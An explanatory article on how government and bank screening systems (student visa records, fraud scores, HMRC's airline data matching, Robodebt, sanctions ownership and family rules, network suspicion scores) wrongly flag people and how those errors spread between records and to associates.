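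The government also argued that Bushireddy should have used the Privacy Act, which lets people ask agencies to correct their records. But only citizens and permanent residents can sue under it, so she could not have used it. The government's third argument, that a termination had no legal effect, conflicted with the DHS website. Sooknanan also asked why ICE would have terminated thousands of records if doing so changed nothing.

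She then held that the termination was arbitrary and capricious, the standard American courts use to set aside agency decisions that lack a rational connection to the facts. Under the regulations, a conviction ends student status only if the crime was violent and could bring more than a year in prison. Bushireddy had no conviction, and shoplifting is not a violent crime. The court barred the government from terminating her record for any reason outside the statutes and regulations. Sooknanan followed the reasoning in *Patel*, which was decided the same way in February.

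Neither ruling settles what notice the students were owed. Sooknanan found the decision unlawful on other grounds and so did not rule on the due process claim. An agency with a defensible reason for termination could still argue that it need not warn anyone in advance.

The State Department apparently left the students' visas revoked even after their SEVIS records were restored. These students can stay and study, but if they take a trip home they need a new visa to return, and the department that revoked the old one decides whether to grant it.

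### Catch and Revoke

A second program reportedly did use AI. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", in which AI would review student visa holders' social media accounts for sympathy with Hamas. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students*, officials also planned to search government databases, news coverage and lawsuits by Jewish students to find visa holders arrested at campus protests. A department spokesperson confirmed to the Washington Examiner that students who break US law may face visa denial or revocation, but gave no information about software.

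Unions have since sued. In their May 2026 complaint, which the digital rights group EFF (2026) has published, they accuse the government of using automated tools and AI to monitor what noncitizens say online. The allegations are still in litigation, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*.

Court findings on a related campaign describe a more manual method. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Memorandum of Decision* of August 28, 2026, that two immigration provisions are unconstitutional when the government uses them to punish protected speech. The ruling also describes how officials found names, relying on facts from a 2025 trial in Massachusetts that both sides accepted.

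An intelligence team at DHS reviewed about 5,000 people. At least three quarters of the leads came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles students and academics it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5 percent of the people reviewed and sent them to senior DHS and State Department officials.

People reviewed these names and set most of them aside. But Peter Hatch, the official in charge of the analysts, had received no definition of what counted as supporting a terrorist organization. Officials then approved adverse action against almost everyone whose report reached them. The Massachusetts judge found virtually no evidence that anyone had seriously asked whether political speech alone could justify such action.

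These findings concern a list that strangers compiled and analysts checked. They do not establish whether the State Department also ran AI over students' posts, as Axios reported. If the reviewer has no standard for rejecting bad leads, the person affected faces the same problem whether the lead came from a website or a model.

### Official evidence of AI in nominations

Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the FBI's is growing quickly. It listed 50 uses in January 2026, and an FBI official later told a conference that the bureau had approved 139 (FedScoop, 2026). FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* counts 315 entries for the whole Justice Department in the 2025 inventory, 188 of them in active use.

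The AI uses that officials have described come before any decision to nominate someone to the watchlist. An older Department of Justice inventory includes an FBI tool called "Complaint lead value probability", part of the system that handles incoming tips. The FBI also uses AI to transcribe calls to its tip center and to detect altered fingerprints, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*. A tool that ranks tips can still influence who is put on the watchlist, because it affects which tips an agent reads first.

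None of these entries or statements shows software proposing a person for the watchlist or a sanctions target to OFAC, but that is only weak evidence that it never happens. The department acknowledges leaving some information out of the 2025 inventory, and a note in the previous edition, the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* (2025), gives law enforcement sensitivity as a reason for withholding details. The inventory also does not cover the Treasury, which runs OFAC, or the intelligence agencies outside the department that nominate people for the watchlist. It does not show how many nominations began with a software search, what data the software used or how often analysts rejected the result.

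### Where someone judges the individual

To nominate someone to a watchlist, an analyst must connect facts about that person with a written standard, and the screening center checks the result. This involves real judgment, although the center relies heavily on what the nominating agency tells it, and the person has no part in the process.

In the student initiative, DHS and the State Department both handled every name, but there is no sign in the emails that either compared a student's charge with the grounds on which a student can lose status. DHS staff confirmed identities, sorted the charges and asked the State Department to take whatever action it thought right. The State Department compared the names with its visa records and divided them by whether the visa was still valid. DHS then closed the SEVIS records of both groups. Watson maintained that his staff had examined each record for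 criminal history, but such a review is not much use if a dismissed charge counts the same as a conviction.

Under *Mathews*, the burden of an extra check would have been a weak objection, because the information was already in the government's files. Patel's record read "case dismissed", and Bushireddy's spreadsheet entry included the word "DISMISSED". A filter that kept only convictions would have removed both names in seconds. Someone would still have had to read the remaining cases to see whether the crime was violent and how long a sentence it could bring.

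## How fraud systems stop payments and benefits

DHS closed the students' records because a comparison of two databases seemed to show a problem. Benefit agencies also compare databases to find overpayments, for instance by flagging anyone who claims a residents' benefit and has spent 12 weeks abroad. Banks more often use machine learning to detect payment fraud.

A critic can read a matching rule and see its assumptions, for example that an airline record shows where someone was. A learned score combines many statistical associations, and its faults may become apparent only when someone counts its errors.

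### How software scores a payment

Developers build a fraud model from past payments. For each payment they list features, which are facts available at the moment of payment, such as the amount, whether the payee is new and whether the customer has used the same phone with the bank before. They also label each payment fraudulent or genuine. The training program then adjusts the weight of each feature until past frauds tend to score high and genuine payments low.

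Logistic regression, the kind of model behind OpenSanctions' older matcher, adds up the weights and converts the total *z* into a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose, using weights made up for illustration, that *z* starts at −7. A new payee adds 3, an unfamiliar phone adds 2, and a payment that nearly empties the account adds 1.5. An ordinary payment then scores about 0.1 percent, and one with all three features scores 38 percent. Someone who has just bought a phone and is paying the deposit on an apartment would have all three.

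A shop needs an immediate answer on a card payment, so when the fraud score is above the threshold, the bank can usually only approve or refuse it. With a transfer, the bank can hold the money, question the customer, and then release or cancel the payment. If the bank wrongly holds a rental deposit, the customer can lose the apartment. If it wrongly releases a payment to a thief, the thief can move the money through other accounts, and the bank may never recover it.

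The break-even calculation for sanctions alerts also applies here, and the result depends on who pays for each mistake. If a bank must refund a customer who loses $1,000 to fraud, and checking a held payment costs it $5, the break-even chance of fraud is 5/1,005, or about 0.5 percent. If a wrong hold also costs the customer $100 and the bank had to count that, the break-even point would rise to 105/1,105, or 9.5 percent. When the chance of fraud is between those two figures, holding payments saves the bank money but costs customers more than the bank saves. If the bank did not have to refund fraud victims, it would have little reason to hold anything, and the victims would bear the losses.

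### What a false-positive rate measures

As with sanctions alerts, wrongly stopped payments can be a small share of all genuine payments but a large share of the payments stopped. A third measure is the number of genuine payments stopped for each fraudulent one. People use "false-positive rate" for all three.

Firms seldom publish enough for outsiders to calculate all the error rates of their fraud systems. They would need the number of payments stopped, the number of those that proved genuine and the total processed over the same period. Governments have the best-documented error rates for stopped payments, because auditors and courts can demand their records.

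### When the labels are wrong

A model can only learn what its labels record. Suppose an agency overpays 5 percent of the 10,000 benefit claimants in each of two districts. Investigators check 1,000 claimants in the first district and find about 50 overpayments, but check only 100 in the second and find about 5. If the developers label everyone else as honest, the first district appears to have ten times as much fraud. The model then gives that district's residents higher scores, investigators check more of them, and the next set of labels exaggerates the difference further. Some developers use a suspect characteristic as an input, as the Dutch tax authority did with nationality in its risk model for childcare benefits.

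An agency can break this cycle by also investigating people picked at random. These cases show how common overpayments are in each district, whatever the model predicts.

When a bank refuses a payment, it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had let the payment through. If it records every refusal as a fraud prevented, its false positives become training examples of fraud. A benefit agency makes a similar mistake if it records an unanswered letter as proof that the claimant was cheating.

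### HMRC and the airline records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom, but most need not reconfirm anything until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. HMRC used airline data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, to look for such families. The fullest account of this exercise is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The exercise was data matching, and the auditors describe no machine learning.

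In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly selected claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Airlines supply the travel data before departure, so it shows who intended to travel. The Home Office had warned that the data could not establish where anyone lived.

Experienced staff therefore checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, and removed 527 people who seemed to have a continuing job in Britain. A few others were removed for reasons such as death. HMRC opened inquiries into the remaining 3,656 and suspended their payments at once. It found 2,245 of them, or 61 percent, ineligible. An earlier government account, on Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, had given a higher figure, with nearly three quarters non-compliant.

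The pilot wrongly suspended 1,411 people, about 0.7 percent of the eligible claimants in the sample but 39 percent of the suspensions. HMRC projected savings of £14 for every pound spent and won approval to expand the pilot.

Three things changed between the pilot and the first full rollout, which began in August 2025:

- HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
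- Claimants who had traveled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, where the pilot had used a much shorter one. HMRC had not tested the long version.
- The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started.

Staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the exercise as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risks.

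By October HMRC had opened 23,794 inquiries and suspended payment in every one. Many of the claimants had never left, or had come back by a route the airline data did not cover, such as a ferry or the Channel Tunnel. Some had canceled a trip shortly before the flight. Some records belonged to the wrong person. Some children had been born after the absence in question, an error that became more likely once the search went back five years.

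Northern Ireland had the worst results. People could fly out of Belfast, fly back through Dublin and cross the land border without their return appearing in the data. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants under inquiry were eligible, so nine out of ten suspensions there were false positives.

HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making, since staff decided whether to suspend each payment. But those staff opened more than 5,000 inquiries in one week of October. That stage no longer included the check most likely to change their minds, so they decided each case without the information needed to reach a different decision.

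Complaints from claimants and MPs made the problem plain by mid-October. HMRC stopped opening inquiries at the end of the month, brought back a simpler payroll check and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. The check alone restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. These are the auditors' figures as of April 2026:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
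| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

If HMRC had run the simple payroll check first, those 5,327 people would have kept their payments, and about half of the remaining suspensions would have been correct, still below the pilot's 61 percent. HMRC attributes the difference to the telephone process, which accepted less evidence. The longer search period may also have contributed.

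The National Audit Office said in its press summary that more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning. That figure appears to leave out people whom the payroll check later cleared. Including them, the number was over 14,000. By late July 2026, according to Marks, the suspensions had affected about 14,400 eligible claimants and 9,300 ineligible ones, so roughly six in ten were of people entitled to the money.

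Those proportions changed over several months. In January 2026, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that just under 5 percent of the claimants had been found non-compliant. Another 5,600 had not answered letters or calls, and HMRC deemed them to have left the country. By the end of February, the ineligible share of closed cases was 41 percent. Eligible people had replied quickly, while the findings against others came late and in many cases seem to have been based on a lack of reply. Most of those who didn't reply may well have emigrated, but someone who had moved to another British address could look the same in the file. A fraud model trained on these outcomes would learn to treat failure to answer a letter as fraud.

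The auditors could not calculate eligible families' average wait because HMRC did not have the data. HMRC had resolved 93 percent of these families' cases by the end of December, which left about 1,000 eligible claimants waiting at least two months after their suspension. By April, it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each.

The revised process began in March 2026. HMRC now checks payroll records first, excludes Northern Irish claimants who traveled to Ireland, and uses ferry and rail data as well as flights. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it makes a decision. They can send evidence online and need two kinds of documents instead of four.

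The month's warning costs little compared with the estimated savings. A month of Child Benefit for one child is about £117 at 2026-27 rates. Paying it to all 9,300 ineligible claimants in the first rollout would have cost about £1.1 million, or £1.8 million if each had two children. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million.

By July 27 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 inquiries under the new process and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. That share could change considerably, as the early figure did in the first rollout, and it may rise as deadlines pass for people who have not replied. HMRC expects to save less than the £350 million it first forecast. To make up some of the shortfall, it proposes to lengthen the search period again, this time deliberately and with a check for absences that predate the claim.

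### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was also automated without machine learning. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) describes how it worked between July 2015 and November 2019. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the averaged figure was higher, the department treated the difference as a possible overpayment.

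Suppose a casual worker's tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claimed no benefits in them. In the other 13 she had no work, received benefits and correctly reported no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income she reported | No claim | A$0 |
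| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The department would see A$13,000 of undeclared income. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would cut it to A$50, so the recipient would seem to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. A 10 percent penalty would bring the bill to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

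The tax office's total was accurate. The mistake was to infer from it when she had earned the money, which works only if earnings are steady. Australian benefit law required the department to use actual fortnightly income. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford counts more than 20 changes to the law since 1980 meant to encourage claimants to take irregular work. Claimants who took such work were therefore among the most likely to receive a false debt.

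Claimants then had to disprove the calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, compared this with earlier practice in passages reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. Compliance officers had previously examined the file, talked to the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the recipient received a gross income figure, and the department raised a debt unless she supplied details that contradicted it.

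That could mean finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. The department could have asked the employer. Michigan's unemployment agency drew a similar inference from silence. Its MiDAS software treated people who did not answer a questionnaire as fraudsters.

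Officials had reason to know that the method was unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the legislation. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing stating that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

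Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The scheme continued even though an administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as evidence of a debt. Some of the people it pursued did owe money once officials recalculated their income properly, so fewer than 433,000 owed nothing.

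Recipients brought a class action in November 2019, the month the scheme ended. A 2021 settlement gave them A$112 million. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the payment was interest, and the government also agreed not to pursue invalid debts. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a more serious allegation, misfeasance in public office, which means that officials knew their conduct was unlawful or were reckless about whether it was, and knew it would harm people or did not care.

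Two recipients sought to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Beach approved the agreement on June 23, 2026, with up to A$73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs. The case settled without a trial, so no court has ruled on the misfeasance claim.

Most people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss if the government took money from them. If it took nothing, they can get A$1,000 by showing that the demand harmed them. Recipients with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Some relatives can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to a death. People get nothing if they answered the department's letter and officials then based their debt on the income they had supplied.

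About 125,000 people registered for the settlement, less than a third of the number who received unlawful demands, according to The New Daily (2026). If the administrator paid out the whole fund after deducting A$35 million for the firm that funded the litigation, each registrant would receive an average of about A$3,500. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists October 2026 to March 2027 as the period for fixed payments. Individual payments are due to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

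## How an error spreads to associates

Each false Robodebt claim came from a calculation about the recipient's own income, but other systems count people's connections against them. An associate is a person or company drawn in through a link to someone already suspected, such as a family tie, a shareholding, a payment or a shared address. The link is often real, so identity checks that clear people who only share a suspect's name don't help. The mistake may be in the suspected person's file, which the associate has usually never seen.

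### Ownership

OFAC treats a company as blocked if one or more blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or through other companies, even if the company is not on OFAC's list.

If OFAC mistakenly lists a businessman who owns 60 percent of a shipping company, and that company owns 50 percent of a warehouse operator, American banks must freeze the property of both companies. His economic share of the warehouse operator is only 30 percent, but the 50 percent rule applies to each ownership link separately, and both links meet the threshold. If the warehouse operator owned half of a third company, banks would have to freeze its property too, although his share of it would be 15 percent. OFAC has made no finding about any of these companies or their other owners.

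The holdings of listed people are also added together. If he owned 40 percent of another firm and a correctly listed person owned 10 percent, the mistake about him would be enough to block that firm.

A name search cannot find companies that are not on the list, so vendors sell databases that trace shareholdings through company registers. These databases match records, then multiply and add the shareholdings. If a register is out of date, they can tie a company to an owner who sold his shares years ago.

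Without such a rule, a listed person could found companies faster than OFAC could list them. The rule also helps when the original listing was wrong, because the companies' status depends entirely on the owner's, and their restrictions end as soon as OFAC removes him. Until then, they have no listing of their own to contest.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, adopted the same threshold for its Entity List, which names foreign companies and people to whom exporters may not send certain American goods without a license. The restrictions had previously covered a listed company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. The new Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), extended them to any foreign company in which listed entities own a stake of 50 percent or more.

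BIS argued that listed companies had been able to set up new firms to deceive exporters, and that it had to keep issuing rules to list those firms. The objection is that a subsidiary is restricted because of its parent's listing, without anyone examining or voting on its own conduct. To put a company on the Entity List, a committee of officials needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a mistaken entry is harder to undo than to make.

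BIS accepted a version of this objection for two other lists. It did not extend the Affiliates Rule to its Unverified List, which covers companies whose use of American goods it could not check, because their affiliates might not meet that list's standard. It also left out people under denial orders, which take away export privileges. A separate procedure already gives people related to them notice and a chance to respond, but a subsidiary covered by the Affiliates Rule can only ask for a change to the listing afterward.

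The rule made exporters strictly liable, so an honest mistake about ownership was no defense. The government's searchable list would no longer name every restricted company. An exporter who knew that a listed company held a share in a customer, but could not work out the customer's ownership, had to settle the question, apply for a license or find an exception. BIS also called significant minority stakes and shared board members warning signs. An exporter short of time could drop such a customer even if the rule did not cover that customer.

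The Affiliates Rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the delay to US-China trade relations. The rule will return in January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

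### Relatives and other associates

The Intercept's *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (2013), a leaked official manual that the government has since replaced, has a section on exceptions to the US terrorist watchlist's reasonable suspicion standard. These exceptions support immigration and visa screening. Immigration law helps explain why officials want them, since a foreigner can be refused entry for being the spouse or child of someone barred over terrorist activity in the previous five years. The law exempts relatives who did not know of the activity and could not reasonably have known. But a watchlist entry records the relationship, and the relative may have had no chance to explain what they knew.

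EU sanctions have led to many more public rulings on relatives. The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, decides whom to list. The General Court hears challenges, and the Court of Justice hears appeals.

The argument for listing relatives is that someone who expects a freeze can put a house or a company in his wife's name and go on using it. Courthouse News cites a Financial Times report that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group, got around British sanctions by putting utilities in his mother's name. The argument against is that a relative can lose access to her money because of a tie she did not choose and cannot end. She would also have to prove that she is not hiding anything for the sanctioned person.

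In *Tay Za* (2012), the Court of Justice annulled the listing of a young man whose father was a prominent businessman in Myanmar. The Council had presumed that the families of such businessmen benefited from the military government's policies. The court required evidence connecting the son himself to the regime.

Prigozhin's mother, Violetta Prigozhina, won on similar grounds. EU officials regarded her as a co-owner of several of his businesses, but the General Court found that the Council had established only a family relationship between them when it listed her (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the restrictive measures applied to Ms Violetta Prigozhina*, 2023). The judges accepted that a supporter of the Russian government might press people close to him to help him get around a freeze (EU Law Analysis, 2023), but the Council still had to prove the association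 first.

The court victory of Yevgeny Prigozhin's mother had little immediate effect. Espreso's *EU court lifts European sanctions against Yevgeny Prigozhin's mother* quotes an EU statement that the judgment concerned only the original decision of February 2022, so the asset freeze and travel ban still applied.

Evidence beyond kinship is sometimes easy to find. In 2024 the General Court upheld the listing of the former wife of Alexei Mordashov, a Russian steel magnate. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Court Upholds Close Family Member Sanctions Listing Criteria* (2024) reports that the judges relied on the couple's four children, their shared surname and his transfer of more than $1.6 billion to her. They took the transfer as a sign of trust.

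The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the general test in August 2025 in *Elena Petrovna Timchenko v Council of the European Union* (2025). Relatives count as associated only if they have common interests that go beyond those inherent in any family. The interests need not be commercial. Timchenko and her husband, a sanctioned billionaire, had founded a charitable foundation together, and both had substantial powers in it. She argued that charity work was part of ordinary married life. The court dismissed her appeal because the rule was meant to prevent evasion, so "associated" had a broad meaning.

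In June 2023 the Council also gave itself the power to list immediate family members of leading Russian businesspeople if the relatives benefit from them. The General Court applied this rule in June 2026 in *Anastasia Ignatova v Council of the European Union* (2026). Ignatova is the stepdaughter of Sergei Chemezov, who runs the Russian state defense company Rostec. She was 17 when her mother married him, and said she had never depended on him. The court held that immediate family includes anyone whose family tie is close enough that a businessman could use them to disperse his assets. The Council did not need further evidence that the two were close, and the court disregarded her appearance in the Pirelli calendar, which the Council had cited as such evidence.

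The Council still had to show that she benefited from Chemezov. The court relied on an 85-meter yacht that she said she had inherited from her godfather, a Ukrainian businessman. He had owned 49 percent of a Rostec subsidiary, and port records showed that Chemezov had used the yacht before she received it. She said she had since sold it for €95 million. The judges did not decide whether the sale was real, because even if it was, she would still have had the proceeds.

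That is a fairly strong case, but one part of the court's reasoning could help an error spread. The Council had submitted an article by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, and a Moscow Times article that repeated its information. Ignatova objected that the second article was only a summary. The court held that the repetition strengthened the evidence, since she had not questioned the newspaper's credibility. If the first article had been wrong, the second would have repeated the mistake and made it look better supported.

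The court also recalled a 2024 ruling that the Council cannot use the association rule to list someone for a link to a person who is on the list only as an associate. This limits the association rule to one step, whereas OFAC's ownership rule can extend through any number of companies. Ignatova argued that her link to Chemezov ran through her mother, but the court held that the limit did not apply to the family rule and that the Council had in any case linked her directly to him.

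Relatives who win may have to sue again, because the Council renews its listings. In 2024 the General Court ruled for Pavel Ezubov, a cousin of the aluminum magnate Oleg Deripaska, finding that he had received the assets through business dealings. He sued again over a later decision, and eucrim's *CJEU Rulings on Restrictive EU Measures against Russia* reports that he won in June 2025.

Galina Pumpyanskaya's case clearly shows how an error can spread to a relative. The Council listed her as benefiting from her husband, whom it classified as a leading businessman operating in Russia. She won a first case in 2024, as the General Court noted in its second judgment, but the Council kept her on the list. According to Solicitors Journal's *Pumpyanskaya v Council*, the court also annulled the later listing because the Council had wrongly classified her husband, though the family tie was never in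 doubt.

### Network scores

A bank can also let software decide how much suspicion a link carries. One method, label propagation, starts with a few accounts that investigators have marked as suspicious and spreads part of the suspicion to the accounts they deal with. The formula is

F = *a*WF + (1 − *a*)Y

Y is the list of starting labels, with 1 for a marked account and 0 for the rest. F is the list of final scores. W records the links, scaled so that each account's links add up to 1, so WF gives the average score of each account's neighbors. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of an account's score comes from its neighbors rather than its own label. The software applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

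In a hypothetical chain of three accounts, A deals with B, B deals with C, and *a* is 0.5. An investigator marks A by mistake. The bank raises an alert at any score above 0.15.

| Account | A marked | B marked, A cleared | A and B both marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

In the first column, B's score is high enough for an alert. Suppose the bank treats that alert as a finding and marks B, then discovers its mistake about A and removes A's mark. In the second column, A scores 0.33 and triggers an alert again, this time because of its link to B, which the bank marked only because of A. C, which was below the threshold before, now triggers an alert too, although none of the three has done anything wrong.

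The choice of *a* matters as much as the threshold. While only A is marked, B's score is *a* / (2(1 + *a*)), which exceeds the 0.15 threshold when *a* is above about 0.43. If *a* is above about 0.72, C also triggers an alert.

The mathematics is correct, but the bank made the mistake of feeding an output of the formula back in as if it were an investigator's finding. To avoid this, the bank has to record where each mark came from and, when it clears A, delete every mark that depended on A. All three scores then return to zero.

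Averaging also passes more of an error on to accounts with few links. With *a* at 0.5, an account that deals only with A takes on half of A's score, while an account with 100 equally weighted links takes on one two-hundredth of it. A cleaner with a single employer is therefore more exposed to a mistake about that employer than a supermarket is to a mistake about one shopper.

*Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (Zheng, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses a close relative of this method, personalized PageRank, which measures how strongly each account connects to a chosen starting account. The paper combines it with a machine-learning model that learns from the pattern of payments between accounts. Banks can improve this shared model without exchanging customer records. On 1.4 million transactions across seven markets, the system had a false-positive rate of 6.02 percent and a false-negative rate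 of 5.53 percent.

The paper contrasts this with older rule-based systems, whose false positives often exceed 95 percent, but that figure seems to be a share of alerts. The paper puts suspicious transactions at under 1 percent of the total. If 100 in every 10,000 were suspicious, the new model would catch about 94 and wrongly flag about 596, so roughly six in seven alerts would still be wrong. A bank that started PageRank from those alerts would mostly spread suspicion from innocent accounts. Combining information from several banks at that stage found more guilty accounts while flagging fewer overall.

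Tariq, Kaja and Hassani (2026), in *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling*, warn against guilt by association. Their system also uses personalized PageRank, but it builds a small group around every account instead of starting from known suspects, then looks for groups whose payments are unusual as a whole. One of their datasets, from a real bank, has 385,100 accounts, 600 of them labeled anomalous. A bank that investigated the top 1 percent would open 3,851 files, and even with perfect ranking, at least 3,251 of them would be on accounts without that label.

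Under this system, a stranger could create a link to an account that looks strong. The weight of a payment is its share of everything the sender paid out plus its share of everything the recipient received. The second part keeps a launderer from hiding behind a busy intermediary. But if a stranger sends $20 to an account that has received only $20 from anyone else, the payment is half of the account's income, so the link looks strong.

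### Tornado Cash

Something similar happened with cryptocurrency in August 2022. OFAC had just listed Tornado Cash, a service that pools users' coins so that outsiders cannot match deposits with withdrawals. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Within a day of the listing, somebody began using Tornado Cash to send 0.1 ether, worth less than $200, to the wallets of celebrities and other well-known people, including the television host Jimmy Fallon. Sending small unsolicited payments like these is called dusting, and a wallet's owner cannot refuse them.

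Crypto services screened wallets by tracing where their coins came from, and the dust came from a listed source. The entrepreneur Justin Sun said the lending service Aave had locked him out after he received 0.1 ether. The trading platform dYdX acknowledged blocking many accounts over a connection to Tornado Cash, often one involving trivial amounts, and restored some of them. The software had traced the payments correctly, but the services were wrong to treat any amount of Tornado Cash money as a reason to block, whoever had sent it.

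In September OFAC said that its regulations technically applied to dusting, so an American who received the coins was holding blocked property and had to report it. OFAC added that it would not prioritize pursuing people who reported late if they had no other connection to sanctions. That spared recipients a likely penalty but did not oblige private services to restore their accounts. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025, after a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had exceeded its powers.

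### Copies in other databases

Suspicion can also spread when one agency copies another's records. The best-documented American case began in November 2004, when an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, filled in a paper watchlist form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form asked him to mark the databases in which she should *not* appear. He misread it and marked those in which she should, which unintentionally put her on the No Fly List.

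In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Ibrahim, who was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair, and held her for about two hours. She flew home the next day. The State Department revoked her student visa later that month, and she could not return to finish her studies in person. Over the following years officials removed her from the central watchlist and put her back more than once. From October 2009 they kept her on it under a secret exception to the reasonable suspicion standard.

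She sued in 2006, but the case did not reach trial until December 2013. Kelley had learned of his mistake only at his deposition that September, almost nine years after making it. The government conceded that she posed no threat to national security. Her daughter, an American citizen whom the government never publicly accused of anything, was due to testify. The airline refused to let the daughter board in Kuala Lumpur after US border officials sent it a message about her.

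Judge William Alsup ruled for Ibrahim in January 2014. The government said it had corrected the form error early on, but he noted that suspicious adverse effects had continued through 2005 and 2006. He compared a false watchlist entry to a bad credit report that never goes away, because it spreads from one database to the next. Since removing her from the No Fly List was not enough, he ordered the government to trace the mistaken entry through all its watchlists and records, and to delete it or mark it as wrong.

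An agency can carry out such an order only if it knows where the copies went. To withdraw the marks that came from A, the bank in the chain example also has to know where they went.

The Dutch tax authority kept its own list, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, or fraud signaling system), from 2013 until February 2020, when it shut the system down. FSV was a database of suspicions recorded by staff and used no machine learning. It listed about 270,000 people, who did not know they were on it and so could not object. Tips and fraud reports were stored together with requests for information from other agencies. Some people were refused a payment plan for their tax debts because of an entry.

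The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million in April 2022 after finding that FSV had no legal basis, that some entries were wrong or out of date, and that others had been kept too long.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The same tax authority also paid childcare benefits to parents. In 2013 it set up a team to pursue agencies and advisers it suspected of organizing fraud. The team's eleventh case, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of the agency's clients and demanded proof that they were entitled to them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined the treatment of 232 families. A later advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner put the number of parents at about 300.

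This was a manual investigation. The authority also used a machine-learning model to choose benefit claims for checking, but officials suspected the CAF 11 parents because of the agency they used. In cases of this kind, officials assumed that 80 percent of the clients were cheating. Even if they had been right, about 60 of 300 families would have lost their benefits wrongly, and because officials stopped all the payments at once, they had no way to tell which ones.

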